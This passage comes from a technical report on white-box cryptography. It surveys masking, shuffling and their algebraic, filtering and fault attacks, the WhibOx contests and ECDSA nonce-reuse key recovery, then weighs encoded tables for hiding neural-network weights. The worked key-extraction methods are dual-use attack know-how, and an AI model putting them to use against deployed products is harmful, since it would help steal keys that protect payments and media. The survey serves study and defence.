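| 6 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 | z₂ ⊕ z₄ = 1 | 0 |

With the right key guess, runs 3 and 5 together give z₃ = 1. Run 4 then gives z₄ = 1, run 1 gives z₁ = 1 and run 2 gives z₂ = 0. These values also satisfy run 6, so the shares are v₁, v₃ and v₄. With the wrong guess, the first five runs give z₃ = z₄ = 1 and z₁ = z₂ = 0. Run 6 requires z₂ ⊕ z₄ to be 0, but these values make it 1, so the equations have no solution and she rejects the guess.

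Each run beyond the number of unknowns roughly halves the chance that a wrong guess fits by accident, so a few dozen extra runs are enough. Biryukov and Udovenko estimate that the attack takes about 500 million steps for a window of 1,000 bits and 256 key guesses. The estimate does not depend on the number of shares, so adding more does not help the defender unless they spread over a larger window. The attack works because a debugger gives exact values. It would fail on a smartcard, where measurement noise would make many of the equations wrong.

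### Nonlinear masking

Biryukov and Udovenko proposed shares that no linear equation can recombine:

x = ab ⊕ c

The program picks a and b at random and sets c to x ⊕ ab. The product ab is 0 in 75% of runs, and in those runs c equals x. No other linear combination of a, b and c matches x more often. A quarter of the attacker's equations are therefore wrong, and the system has no solution even for the right key.

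That 75% amounts to a correlation of 0.5, which basic DCA detects easily. Biryukov and Udovenko therefore recommended splitting a, b and c again with linear masking. The linear layer is meant to stop DCA, and the nonlinear layer is meant to stop LDA. They proved that the nonlinear scheme resists LDA as long as the attacker can't predict the random bits. Wang describes the security of the combination as a conjecture.

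The protection adds a lot of computation. To exclusive-or two masked values (a, b, c) and (d, e, f), the program first refreshes both with new random bits and then computes a ⊕ d, b ⊕ e and c ⊕ f ⊕ ae ⊕ bd. By the designers' later count, each original exclusive-or becomes 33 operations and each AND becomes 43, each requiring six random bits.

The attacker can respond with higher-degree decoding, which adds products of recorded bits to her equations. If a, b and c are among the recorded bits, she treats ab as one more recorded bit, and x = ab ⊕ c becomes linear again. She doesn't know which product she needs, so she has to include them all. A window of 1,000 bits has 499,500 products of two bits, and including them raises the work of solving the system from about 2.5 × 10⁸ steps to about 10¹⁶. If a scheme multiplies three random bits, she also has to include products of three.

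An attacker can avoid much of this work by studying how the values depend on each other. Biryukov and Udovenko divided the designer's task into value hiding, which protects against analysis of recorded values, and structure hiding, which conceals the layout of the computation. They solved part of value hiding and left structure hiding to future work. In 2020 Goubin, Rivain and Wang published an attack that exploits the exposed structure. It locates the shares by recording which values feed into which operations. For example, the standard masked AND multiplies every share of y by x₁, so an attacker who collects everything the program multiplies by x₁ has all the shares of y in one group and no longer has to search through millions of combinations.

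### Dummy shuffling

Shuffling is another defence borrowed from smartcards. AES applies the same S-box to 16 bytes, and the program can process them in an order that changes with the input. The program must also shuffle their places in memory, because otherwise an attacker who sees memory addresses can put the recorded values back in order.

Shuffling alone does little against attacks that use linear algebra. The exclusive-or of all 16 S-box outputs is the same in any order, so the attacker can still predict this linear combination. If she varies one plaintext byte and holds the other 15 fixed, the sum depends on a single key byte, apart from a constant. Biryukov and Udovenko defeated ordinary shuffling in *Dummy Shuffling against Algebraic Attacks in White-box Implementations* (2021) by comparing pairs of runs whose inputs differed in chosen ways.

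Their remedy was to add dummy slots. The program runs the same computation several times, once on the real data and otherwise on random data, and hides which slot is real. A sum over all the slots now includes random values, so the attacker can't predict it. They proved that with t dummy slots and an extra step that refreshes the data, the program resists decoding attacks of every degree up to t. They also gave a successful attack of higher degree, so the limit is exact.

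Dummy shuffling takes much less computation than their earlier scheme. With one dummy slot, an exclusive-or takes two operations, and an AND takes eight operations and one random bit. But dummy slots don't stop ordinary correlation attacks. With one real slot and three dummies, a bit recorded from any one slot correlates at about 0.25 with the correct prediction, because that slot holds the real computation in one run in four. So dummy shuffling also needs linear masking. The proof assumes that the attacker can't find the source of the random bits or inject errors, but an attacker with a debugger will certainly try both.

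### Equations with errors, and how to remove them

Nonlinear masking and dummy shuffling both work by making some of the attacker's equations false. Solving linear equations when an unknown fraction of them are false is called learning parity with noise. It is hard in general, but much easier when few equations are false.

The simplest method is to pick as many equations as there are unknowns, solve them, test the answer on the remaining equations, and start again if it fails. With 100 unknowns and a quarter of the equations false, an attacker would need about 3 trillion tries to pick a set with no false equations. If one in eight is false, she would need about 630,000.

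In 2021, Seker, Eisenbarth and Liskiewicz published a lighter form of nonlinear masking, which combines a product of random bits with any number of linear shares. A longer product protects better against higher-degree decoding, but it also equals 0 more often, which leaves the attacker with fewer false equations. A product of two random bits equals 1 in a quarter of runs, and a product of three in an eighth. Charlès and Udovenko exploited this in an attack in *LPN-based Attacks in the White-box Setting* (2023), and every version of the scheme proved weak against it.

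A year later, Charlès and Udovenko (2024) found a way to remove the errors altogether. Their attack, described in *White-box filtering attacks breaking SEL masking*, keeps only the runs in which a chosen recorded bit has a particular value. Suppose x = ab ⊕ c₁ ⊕ c₂ and the chosen bit is a. In the runs where a is 0, the product ab is also 0, so x always equals c₁ ⊕ c₂ and LDA works again with no false equations. The attacker doesn't know which bit is a, so she tries each one in turn. She needs about twice as many runs because she discards half of them. The attack works however many bits are multiplied together, because the product is 0 whenever one of them is 0.

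The number of steps in the filtering attack grows with the fourth power of the window size and is on the order of 10¹² for a 1,000-bit window. Charlès and Udovenko point out that earlier attacks became exponentially harder as the designer raised the degree or added linear shares. Neither change helps against filtering.

### The WhibOx contests

Most of these ideas came out of a public contest or were first seriously tested in one. In the WhibOx contests, designers submit white-box programs and everyone else is invited to try to extract the keys. According to WhibOx, the motive was that companies were building white-box products with secret designs, because nobody knew how to build one with a scientific basis for its security.

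Under the rules of WhibOx (2017), designers submitted C source code that encrypted with AES-128 under a key they chose. The source was limited to 50 MB, and the compiled program to 20 MB of storage, 20 MB of memory and one second per block. Contestants could stay anonymous and did not have to explain their designs or attacks. A program that survived n days earned n(n + 1)/2 points, and its score fell back to zero at the same pace once someone broke it. An attacker received the program's score at the time of the break. Only each contestant's best program or best break counted.

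| Contest | Cipher | Programs | Breaks | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES-128 | 94 | 877 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES-128 | 27 | – | Three programs outlasted the contest |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 898 | Under 33 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | – | – | – |

Only 13 of the 94 programs in the 2017 contest lasted more than a day. The winner, by Biryukov and Udovenko, earned 406 points, which corresponds to 28 days, although the organisers' closing slides for WhibOx (2019) give 29. The next-best designer earned 78 points, which corresponds to 12 days.

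WhibOx (2019) rewarded small and fast programs. A program that used half the permitted time, storage and memory earned points four times as fast as one at the limits. Attackers could also earn points by decrypting ciphertexts without finding the key, which tests one-wayness, but according to the slides every such success followed a complete break. Biryukov and Udovenko wrote all three programs still unbroken at the deadline. Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke one after the contest, and two teams broke the others about a month after the contest ended. Wang reports that the data-dependency attack works on all three. One of the three also used shuffling, which the attackers defeated by deliberately introducing errors.

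### How the 2017 winner fell

Goubin, Paillier, Rivain and Wang were the only team to break the 2017 winner during the contest. The program used linear masking, so linear decoding analysis (LDA) could recover its key. But the team first had to find where in the program to apply LDA, and most of the stages Wang describes are reverse engineering.

The attackers first stripped away the obfuscation around the cipher and found a bitsliced program, which computes AES as a long sequence of operations on single bits and uses the width of the processor's registers to handle many of them at once. They rewrote this code to assign each variable only once, which turned it into a circuit where every value has one origin and its later uses can be traced. Then they shrank the circuit. They flipped intermediate values and checked whether the ciphertext changed, which exposed the random bits.

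Next they mapped how the remaining values depended on each other, to find parts of the circuit small enough to attack. They used algebra only after this, solving linear equations like those in the example above to identify the shares and the key.

The algebra applies to any linear masking, but much of the earlier work was specific to this program and would have to be redone for one obfuscated differently. Much of the 28 days therefore reflects the time skilled people needed to understand the code, which makes the total a poor measure of the masking's strength.

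### Why ECDSA is fragile

The contests of 2021 and 2024 replaced AES with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which signs messages with a private key so that anyone with the public key can check them. To sign a message with hash h, the program picks a secret number k, called a nonce, and calculates a number r from it by elliptic-curve arithmetic that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. It then calculates s so that

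s·k = h + r·d

where d is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed 256-bit prime. The signature is the pair r and s.

An attacker knows h, r and s but not k or d. Each further signature gives her another equation and another unknown nonce, so she never has enough equations. But if the program uses the same nonce twice, she has two equations for two unknowns. In a toy version modulo 11, suppose that the hashes 2 and 6 produce signatures with the same r, which is 5, and that s is 5 for one and 10 for the other:

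5k = 2 + 5d

10k = 6 + 5d

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 5k = 4 modulo 11, so k is 3, because 15 leaves a remainder of 4. Then 5d = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so d is 7.

Ordinary ECDSA avoids this by choosing the nonce k at random each time. A white-box program can't rely on outside randomness, for the same reason that masking can't, so it has to derive k from the message. Bauer, Drexler and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, analysed all 97 programs from the 2021 contest. In 29 of them, the designer used the computer's clock as a source of randomness, but an attacker can replace the clock's reading with a constant. In 33 programs, they found two messages with the same nonce. Some of these programs were probably disguised copies of the organisers' example, which signed the hashes 0 and 1 with the same nonce.

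Related nonces are almost as bad. If changing one part of the hash always shifts k by the same unknown amount, four signatures give four equations in four unknowns. Bauer and colleagues used this method to break 49 of the programs, including the 33, from their inputs and outputs alone.

Deliberate errors are even more effective. If the attacker corrupts the elliptic-curve calculation so that the program returns a wrong value r′ and a matching s′ but still uses the same k, she has two equations, s·k = h + r·d and s′·k = h + r′·d, which she can solve for k and d. One error is enough, compared with about eight well-placed ones for AES. She doesn't need to control or understand the error, because the program returns the wrong value as part of the signature. She can also check any candidate key immediately against the public key.

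This makes the attack easy to automate. Ledger's *Black-box attacks on white-box ECDSA* (2022) describes a tool that changes random parts of a program and tries to solve the resulting equations. The tool broke 84 of the 97 programs in minutes, without anyone reading their code. Bauer and colleagues found at least one automated attack for every program.

In the final scoreboards of WhibOx (2024), a team from the security company IDEMIA ranked first among designers with 224.03 points. A joint team from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and an independent researcher came second with 160.15. The attackers' table had the same two scores at the top, but with the BSI team first and IDEMIA second. Contestants could not break their own programs, so each team almost certainly broke the other's. WhibOx (2024) gives no totals for programs or breaks. The winning score is 11 times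 that of WhibOx (2021), but it can't be converted into a number of days because scores depend on a program's size and speed as well as how long it goes unbroken.

### What survival time measures

The 2024 result is part of a pattern in which the people who wrote the strongest programs were also among the few who could break strong programs. Biryukov and Udovenko came second among the attackers in 2017 with 78 points and first in 2019 with 728.22, in both years exactly the score of the second-placed design. A program by one of these expert teams therefore faced fewer capable attackers than other entries did, and how long it lasted depended a good deal on whether another expert team had time to attack it that month.

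The scoring distorts the figures too. Bauer and colleagues, who took part in 2021, note that an attacker could gain by delaying the submission of a finished break while the program's score grew. This carried little risk because an attacker who was beaten to it could submit within the same minute and receive the same points. Since only the best break counted, attackers had no reward for breaking many programs, and the number of breaks is a poor measure of a program's strength. No program lasted 33 hours in 2021, so it also mattered whether a designer submitted while most of the attackers were asleep.

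Other features of the contests made the programs easier to break than a commercial product might be. Attackers received the cipher's source code on its own, whereas in a product they would have to find the cipher inside a large compiled application. Bauer and colleagues also thought the 2021 limits on running time ruled out strong countermeasures. Wang, however, says the 2017 limits were looser than a real application's would be, so the winning program might be impractical in a product. The total prize in 2021 and 2024 was $2,000, a modest incentive compared with the value of a key that protects films or payments.

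A fast break is still good evidence of weakness, since none of these distortions would cause a strong program to be broken in a day. Long survival is harder to interpret. Wang takes the longer lifetimes of 2019 as a sign that techniques had improved, and the data-dependency attack that broke the survivors was indeed new. But many of the 2019 entries arrived just before submissions closed, so they had to last only another 20 days to be unbroken at the deadline, whereas the 2017 winner had lasted 28 days.

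## What remains unbroken, and what commercial products rely on

In *White-box Cryptography Revisited*, Bogdanov and Isobe (2015) wrote that they knew of no secure white-box version of a standard block cipher such as DES or AES, and that practical attacks had broken all the published techniques for building one. Summaries of white-box cryptography often make the broader claim that attackers have broken every published scheme. The difference matters for a prediction about model weights because the broader claim includes designs that the evidence does not cover.

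### What the word "every" covers

For *WBSLT*, a paper from the February 2026 NDSS security conference, Shi, Gao and colleagues searched two academic search engines for work on white-box cryptography from 2002 to 2025. They found 80 papers on defences and 164 on attacks. Eleven papers describe a concrete way to protect AES or a similar cipher (one that alternates key additions, S-boxes and linear maps), and key-extraction attacks have broken all eleven designs.

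This supports the claim well, but it leaves out at least 69 of the 80 papers on defences. Shi and colleagues were also presenting their own design, which gave them a reason to count the older ones as broken. Their list mixes complete programs with partial defences such as dummy shuffling.

So the claim holds for published designs that protect a standard cipher in software alone, against an attacker who wants to extract the key. It doesn't cover secret commercial designs, programs that also rely on hardware, or new ciphers made for the white-box setting. It is also weakly supported for the newest designs, which few people have had time to attack.

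### Repairs to masking

The filtering attack of 2024 left designers without a masking scheme that withstood the known automated attacks. Charlès and Udovenko, who found the attack, proposed two replacements a year later in *S5*. One applies dummy shuffling to the program and then splits every bit of the result with linear masking. The reverse order is weaker because an attacker can filter the runs by several recorded bits at once, which takes less work than the designers of dummy shuffling had expected. The other replacement, also called S5, combines shuffling and masking in one scheme and spreads only one of the shares over the slots, which makes the program smaller.

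Charlès and Udovenko proved that their replacements resist decoding attacks up to a chosen degree, but they claim security only against automated attacks that read recorded values. Their claims don't cover injected errors, analysis of the program's structure, or the random bit generator.

*Haystack ciphers* (Charlès and Udovenko, 2025) sets out what a defence of this kind would have to achieve. It treats the values recorded in one run as an encryption of the program's hidden data, buried among unrelated values. Cryptographers have standard tests for encryption. In one, an attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one and has to tell which it is. If she can't do better than guessing, the recorded values should be of little use to her. In a harder test, she may also submit altered ciphertexts and see how they decrypt, which corresponds to injecting errors.

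Charlès and Udovenko call this a minimal requirement. They think designers could plausibly meet it with existing tools, but nobody has clearly done so yet. They also found new fault attacks, including one that breaks any masking based on error-detecting codes. The attacker works out the linear structure of the encoded values and injects errors that fit it, so the program's check does not detect them.

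### A 2026 design for wireless gateways

WBSLT is more ambitious because it is meant to protect a complete AES program. Shi and colleagues designed it for gateways, the small computers that relay sensor data to the internet. Many gateways are unattended, and the devices they serve rarely change their AES keys. The method works for any AES-type cipher. The researchers tested it with LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power wireless protocol, and with two short-range protocols, Zigbee and Bluetooth Low Energy.

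The design keeps the table network of 2002 but blurs the boundaries between rounds. In the older design, the last XOR table in each sum returns a finished nibble. In WBSLT, this table adds only two of the nibble's four bits and passes on both inputs' values for the other two without adding them. Its output therefore has 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits under a single encoding, and the next table finishes the addition. A byte now takes 12 bits, so a table that contains a key byte needs 4,096 entries instead of 256. Each two-bit sum can come from four pairs of inputs, so each nibble has four encoded forms and each byte has 16.

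This blocks the attack of Billet and colleagues in its published form, because the attacker has to invert a table such as f₀₀ and can't when several inputs stand for the same byte. Shi and colleagues also add masking, shuffling and external encodings that mix all 128 bits of the block.

The tables for AES-128 take up 9.78 MB, about 13 times as much as those in the 2002 design. By the researchers' count, 20 of 23 popular gateways have room for them. Encryption ran at 0.18 to 3.29 MB per second, depending on the device. In the radio tests, the program raised power consumption by 2.6% to 4.0% without slowing transmission.

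Shi and colleagues claim that their program resists key extraction and is one-way. They have no proof, and they say that nobody has one for any white-box program of this kind, so they rely on tests of known attacks:

| Attack | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four algebraic attacks | 10,000 programs each | No key found |
| A recent form of DCA, aimed at one key byte | 25,600 | Right byte in 103 cases, where guessing would give 100 |
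| Fault analysis | 1,000 | No key byte found |

The tests are less convincing than they look, because the algebraic attacks require one-to-one maps. The design removes those maps, so the attacks would fail on every program, however many the researchers generated. A serious attacker would adapt the method, perhaps by first working out which of the 16 encoded forms stand for the same byte. Shi and colleagues report no test of that approach.

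They also measure the design by the number of layers in the smallest part an attacker can isolate. The older programs score 5, which Biryukov and Shamir's attack can break. WBSLT scores 50 because no part smaller than the whole program counts as isolable, but that score assumes nobody will find a way to locate the blurred boundaries.

The external encodings explain much of the result for DCA and fault analysis. Shi and colleagues say that DCA is infeasible against a program that has them, and the fault attack they tried works only on encodings of single bytes. The tests therefore don't show how much the unfinished additions or the masking contribute. The external encodings are also inconvenient, since the receiver has to remove them before it can decrypt with ordinary AES. If the gateway applies the input encoding itself, DCA may still work, as it did against Klinec's program.

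The researchers concede that, with 4 × 2⁴⁸ (about 10¹⁵) queries, an attacker could record everything one round does. They rely on the external encodings to stop her from assembling the rounds into a decryption program. They have published their code so others can test it. No break is known after eight months, but this is weak evidence of security because most of the designs that were later broken by algebraic attacks had lasted longer.

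### New ciphers built from large tables

Some designers abandoned AES and invented incompressible ciphers, for which a stolen copy of the program is useless unless it is nearly complete. The ASASA proposals of 2014 were an early attempt, and Bogdanov and Isobe published a family called SPACE in 2015.

Chakraborti's *Security in the White-box Setting* describes the threat as two attackers who work together. One is local, such as malware on the customer's laptop, and can read the whole program but send out only part of it. The other is remote and has to encrypt or decrypt using only what the first one sends.

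SPNbox, which Bogdanov, Isobe and Tischhauser published in 2016, shows how such a cipher works. It splits each block into words, replaces every word with an entry from a secret table, mixes the words with a public linear map and repeats this for several rounds. The table lists every output of a small block cipher, which adds key material and applies the AES S-box 64 times over. The designer chooses the size of the words, and this determines the size of the table:

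| Word size | Entries | Table size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 256 bytes |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 128 KB |
| 32 bits | About 4.3 billion | 16 GB |

The vendor knows the key, so it can calculate entries as needed instead of storing the table. The customer gets just the table. Like a complete table of AES outputs, it contains only inputs and outputs, but it fits on a disk. Extracting the key from the table means breaking the small cipher in the black-box setting.

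The protection against partial copying follows from a simple calculation. Suppose the malware sends out a quarter of the table, and encrypting one block takes s lookups. The remote attacker has each entry she needs with probability 1/4, so she can encrypt a randomly chosen block with probability

(1/4)ˢ

With 64 lookups, this probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, the same as the chance of guessing an AES-128 key. Bogdanov and Isobe call this property space hardness. A cipher has (M, z) space hardness if nobody with less than M bits of the table can process a random block with probability above 2⁻ᶻ.

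The bound weakens quickly as the thief copies more of the table. With half the table and 64 lookups per block, her chance of processing a given block is 2⁻⁶⁴. With nine-tenths, she can process about one block in 850, and with the whole table she can process every block. The largest table would take about 23 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Someone with the whole table can also use it in reverse to decrypt what the program encrypts, so SPNbox is not one-way.

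This goal is easier than hiding an AES key from an attacker who can take anything. Shi and colleagues call it weak white-box cryptography because it restricts what the attacker can take, and they exclude it from their own aims. The designers also reached it by changing the cipher. A film service can do that because it controls both the server and the player, but a payment application tied to the standard cipher cannot.

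How the thief picks her entries also matters. In the strong version of space hardness, she wins if she can produce any correct pair of plaintext and ciphertext, even for a block she chose herself. In *RubikStone*, Yipeng Shi (2024) observed that no existing cipher achieves strong space hardness when the thief may choose each entry after seeing the last, and proposed a new scheme to improve on them. Chakraborti argues that no cipher can achieve it, because the thief can pick a plaintext, request the entries for that block one after another, and calculate the ciphertext.

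In 2016, Fouque, Karpman, Kirchner and Minaud published two designs with security proofs. WhiteBlock provably has a property that closely matches ordinary space hardness. WhiteKey provably meets a stronger definition, under which a thief with a compressed version of the table cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext belongs to. But WhiteKey is not invertible, so nobody could decrypt what it encrypts.

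Some proposals of this kind have been broken. The white-box versions of ASASA were broken within a year. Yoroi, which Koike and Isobe published in 2021, was designed for a device that malware reads repeatedly. It periodically replaces its tables without changing what the cipher computes, so that stolen pieces go out of date. Todo and Isobe broke it within about a year. The old and new tables are related, so a piece of one reveals something about the other. The title of their paper also names SPNbox as a target, which is a reason for caution about the calculation above, because that calculation assumes a thief cannot reconstruct missing table entries.

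*EWEMrl* (Chakraborti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is another attempt to protect against repeated theft. It claims security only against malware that reads the program without altering it and doesn't adapt its choices to what it has already read.

That leaves these proposals from 2021 to 2026 without a known break:

| Proposal | Year | Cipher | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubikStone | 2024 | New | Make partial copies useless |
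| S5, and dummy shuffling followed by linear masking | 2025 | Any | Hide recorded values from automated attacks |
| EWEMrl | 2025 | New | Make partial copies useless even after repeated theft |
| WBSLT | 2026 | AES and similar | Prevent key extraction and decryption |

No outside researchers are known to have tried to break any of them either. WBSLT is the only one that offers a complete program for a standard cipher and is designed to resist key extraction, though it needs external encodings. It is therefore the only candidate for an exception to the narrower claim.

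### How vendors manage without a secure design

Companies have sold white-box programs for years. Shi and colleagues cite a U.S. Payments Forum paper on using white-box code to hide payment keys, and products from Irdeto and Verimatrix that protect films and mobile applications. In *White box crypto*, Paillier (2017) also mentions digital signatures without a dedicated security chip, a market that a European regulation had made possible. Paillier, who works at the company CryptoExperts, said that nobody knew how to build a white-box compiler for AES with proven resistance. He described the field as an engineering exercise against practical hacking.

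Besides secret designs and obfuscated code, vendors can use three further protections, each of which limits the damage from a break.

A program can be bound to a device by requiring a value that only the customer's own phone or laptop supplies, so that a stolen copy fails elsewhere. If ordinary software can read this value, an attacker can too, and can distribute it with the program. Reliable binding needs a chip that uses the value without revealing it, which is why Shi and colleagues exclude binding from a software-only defence. Binding does have a theoretical advantage, because the proof that some secure ciphers cannot be protected as plain programs does not apply to programs bound to hardware.

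A stolen key loses its value when the vendor replaces it. Most published designs build the key into the tables, so a new key requires a whole new set of tables. If the program accepts keys in encoded form, the vendor can instead send a new key in a short message. Changing the key does not protect a film that the customer has already decrypted. Replacement also suits models less well than keys, because a model's weights may be costly to replace.

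If the program has to fetch keys from a server, the vendor can revoke access by refusing keys to a compromised device or an old version of the player. Customers then have to update, and the attacker has to start again with the new version. Revocation depends on the vendor noticing the break, which is harder when a pirate shares only decrypted films than when they post the key.

Wong (2016), in *WhibOx part 4*, reports that Mike Wiener of Irdeto, which had bought Cloakware, described several generations of the company's products and their weaknesses at an industry session that year. The design that followed the published ones resisted the attack of Billet and colleagues but was still vulnerable to DCA and fault analysis. Irdeto replaced it with one meant to withstand both, though Wiener claimed only "some success" against DCA. The company had already made another version because it knew of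 new attacks, which it would not discuss. It also had designs that accept changing keys, and it was trying to do without tables.

Wong doesn't report whether pirates had used these attacks on deployed products, and Wang says only that experts believe some commercial programs are exposed to gray-box attacks. The public evidence therefore shows weaknesses in commercial designs, but not how often criminals exploited them or how much the vendors lost.

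Irdeto's experience also shows a limit of keeping a design secret. Its design was unpublished but still vulnerable to the two attacks that work without knowledge of the design.

### The value of delay

Vendors don't claim that their programs will resist attack forever. Wiener compared the programs to the doors of our homes, which are insecure although the world still works. Another speaker at the session said that the strength a vendor needs depends on how much money attackers can spend. Accepting limited protection is reasonable when a secret soon loses its value. The key to a live football match is worth little the next morning, so a program that takes a week to break would protect it well enough, provided that attackers have to start afresh each time. The argument is weaker for a key that protects a film catalogue for ten years.

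It also depends on knowing how long the delay will be. A buyer cannot work that out from the published record, which covers other designs, and often cannot examine the product. A vendor can hire a laboratory to test the product under a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders see neither the method nor the result. Brecht Wyseur told the 2016 session that about 90% of banks that used white-box code bought it from another company, and that no certification existed. Wong concluded that nobody really knew how secure the products were.

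Wang thinks secrecy was industry's only option. Wiener said Irdeto's customers needed protection immediately and could not wait for a better theory. At the same session, Marc Witteman expected white-box cryptography to matter less as secure chips became common in phones, and Paillier said software could not solve the problem without hardware.

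## How weights are hidden in code, compared part by part with encoded tables

The cancelling encodings of the 2002 cipher design also work in a neural network. One layer can apply a secret map and the next can remove it, so that neither layer stores its original weights. But a network has a fixed nonlinear function between its layers, and the next layer can undo few maps applied before that function. Lookup tables allow more choice because a table is only a list of entries, which can be reordered to match any rearrangement of its inputs.

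### Secret maps between two layers

Leaving out the fixed lists b, two successive layers compute

y = W₂·ReLU(W₁·x)

ReLU is the function φ that replaces every negative number with zero. To hide the weights, the developer picks a secret invertible matrix A and ships A·W₁ and W₂·A⁻¹ instead of W₁ and W₂. The program then computes

W₂·A⁻¹·ReLU(A·W₁·x)

This equals y for every choice of W₂ only if ReLU(A·z) = A·ReLU(z) for every list of numbers z.

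Two tests rule out most matrices. Suppose A has a negative entry in column j, and let z be −1 in position j and zero elsewhere. ReLU(z) contains only zeros, so the right-hand side is zero. But A·z contains a positive number, which ReLU keeps, so the two sides differ. Now suppose a row of A has two positive entries, p and q. Let z be 1 in the position that p multiplies, −1 in the position that q multiplies, and zero elsewhere. For that row, the right-hand side gives p and the left-hand side gives ReLU(p − q), which is smaller. Each row can therefore have at most one nonzero entry, which must be positive. Since A is invertible, each row and each column has exactly one. Such a matrix can reorder the numbers passed between the layers and multiply each by a positive factor, but it can't combine them.

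In the example below, W₁ has the rows (1, 2) and (1, −3), W₂ has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), and the input is (2, 1). The second column uses a matrix that swaps and scales, and the third uses one that mixes.

| | No secret map | A = (0, 2), (5, 0) | A = (1, 1), (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix in the program | (1, 2), (1, −3) | (2, −6), (5, 10) | (2, −1), (1, −3) |
| Values before ReLU | 4, −1 | −2, 20 | 3, −1 |
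| Values after ReLU | 4, 0 | 0, 20 | 3, 0 |
| Second matrix in the program | (3, 1), (2, 5) | (0.5, 0.6), (2.5, 0.4) | (3, −2), (2, 3) |
| Output | 12, 8 | 12, 8 | 9, 6 |

Swapping and scaling preserves the output, while mixing gives a wrong answer. But swapping and scaling also keeps the ratios within each row. The row (1, 2) has become (5, 10), so its second number is still twice its first. Deeper in the network, the previous layer's map shuffles and rescales the columns too, which makes the pattern harder to see.

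Other nonlinear functions allow even less. Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) about 1.95, so doubling the input does not double the output, which rules out scaling and leaves only the shuffle.

A thief may not need to find A. The two matrices in the second column form a working network with the same outputs as the original, so she can copy, run or fine-tune it. This is code lifting, and the developer needs something like an external encoding to prevent it.

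### Where general matrices fit

Language models also contain products with no nonlinear function in between, and there the developer has more freedom. The most important are in attention, the part of a model that relates the words of a text to one another. For each word or fragment of a word (a token), the model computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It multiplies queries by keys to score how much each token should influence each other token. If q and k are such lists, written as rows, the score is q·kᵀ, where ᵀ turns a row into a column. The developer can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix M and the key weights by the transpose of M⁻¹:

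(q·M)·(k·(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = q·M·M⁻¹·kᵀ = q·kᵀ

M may mix the numbers in any way, because it cancels before the model applies a nonlinear function to the scores. But many recent models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position before multiplying them. In those models, M must commute with the rotations, which leaves far fewer choices. The same trick works on a second pair of matrices in attention, which produces the result from the scores, and the rotations don't affect that pair.

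A scheme can also hide the first layer's weights with maps that ReLU would block, because a matching change to the input cancels them in the product. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) does this for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. A secret key determines which rows of weights to swap and which to flip in sign, and the device applies the same swaps and flips to the input. For m rows, the key has m bits for the flips and m/2 for the swaps, so 4,096 rows need 6,144 bits, or 768 bytes. The part of the device that transforms the input has to hold this key, so the scheme reduces the problem of hiding a large matrix to hiding 768 bytes.

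### A large number of possible shuffles

A layer with 4,096 neurons has 4096! possible orders, or about 2⁴³²⁵⁰. If an attacker can recognise each neuron separately, for example by comparing it with those of a similar public model, she needs at most 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, comparisons to recover the order. The number of possible orders is therefore not a measure of security, and neither is the number of ways to construct one key table in the cipher, 2⁷⁶⁹.

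### What encoded tables would cost

A developer could avoid the limits of ReLU by turning every step into a lookup table, as the cipher design does. The estimates that follow are simple arithmetic, not measurements of a working system.

Muir's white-box AES uses 508 KB to hide a 16-byte key, a ratio of about 32,500 to 1. Other ciphers can take more space. *A White-box ARIA Implementation* (Kim, 2024) uses 7,696 tables and 1,984 KB for ARIA, a South Korean standard cipher.

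In an encoded version of a language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, a table with 256 one-byte entries would replace each multiplication of a weight by a number from the previous layer. The table would decode the incoming byte, multiply it by the weight, round the product to a byte and encode the result. The program would need more tables to add the encoded products, just as the cipher needs tables for exclusive-or. A full table for the sum of two encoded bytes has 65,536 entries, or 64 KB, and the network performs about one addition per weight.

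| Version | Bytes per weight | Total for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 1 | 7 GB |
| A product table for each weight, without additions | 256 | 1.8 TB |
| Product tables and full addition tables | 65,792 | 461 TB |
| Product tables and additions split into nibbles | 1,024 | 7.2 TB |
| One set of tables shared by the whole network | 1, plus 128 KB in all | 7 GB |

With full addition tables, the ratio of table size to secret size is only about twice that of white-box AES. That ratio is practical for a 16-byte key but not for 7 GB of weights. These totals are also underestimates, because the sum of thousands of products does not fit in one byte. The program would also make about 14 billion lookups per token, which would take about 14 seconds at a billion lookups per second.

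The product tables would also hide less than the cipher's key tables do, because multiplication followed by rounding, unlike the S-box, is not one-to-one. If weights and inputs run from −128 to 127 and the program divides each product by 128 before rounding, a weight of 3 can give only seven different results, from −3 to 3, while a weight of 100 can give 200. An encoding relabels the results but does not change how many there are, so an attacker could estimate the size of a weight by counting the different entries in its table. Keeping the full 16-bit product would hide every weight except zero, but the tables for adding encoded 16-bit values would be far too large.

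Splitting the additions saves most of the space but weakens the protection. Two bytes can be added with two small tables, one for each nibble, and a carry between them. The two tables take 768 bytes, while a single table for whole bytes takes 64 KB. But each nibble then has only a 4-bit encoding, the kind that differential computation analysis (DCA) exploits. The carry is a single bit, so an encoding can only leave it alone or flip it, and an attacker who watches it learns which pairs of nibbles add up to 16 or more.

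Sharing tables saves even more. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so if every number in the network used the same encoding, 256 product tables and one addition table would be enough. The program would store a byte for each weight to show which table it uses. That list is the original weights with their 256 values relabelled, and because most weights in a trained network are close to zero, frequency counts would reveal much of the relabelling. An attacker could recover the rest from the addition table. If sums wrap around when they exceed a byte, the encoded zero is the value that changes nothing when added. The attacker can then guess which value stands for 1, with only 128 guesses consistent with the table, and add it to itself repeatedly to decode all the others.

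### Disguising the model file

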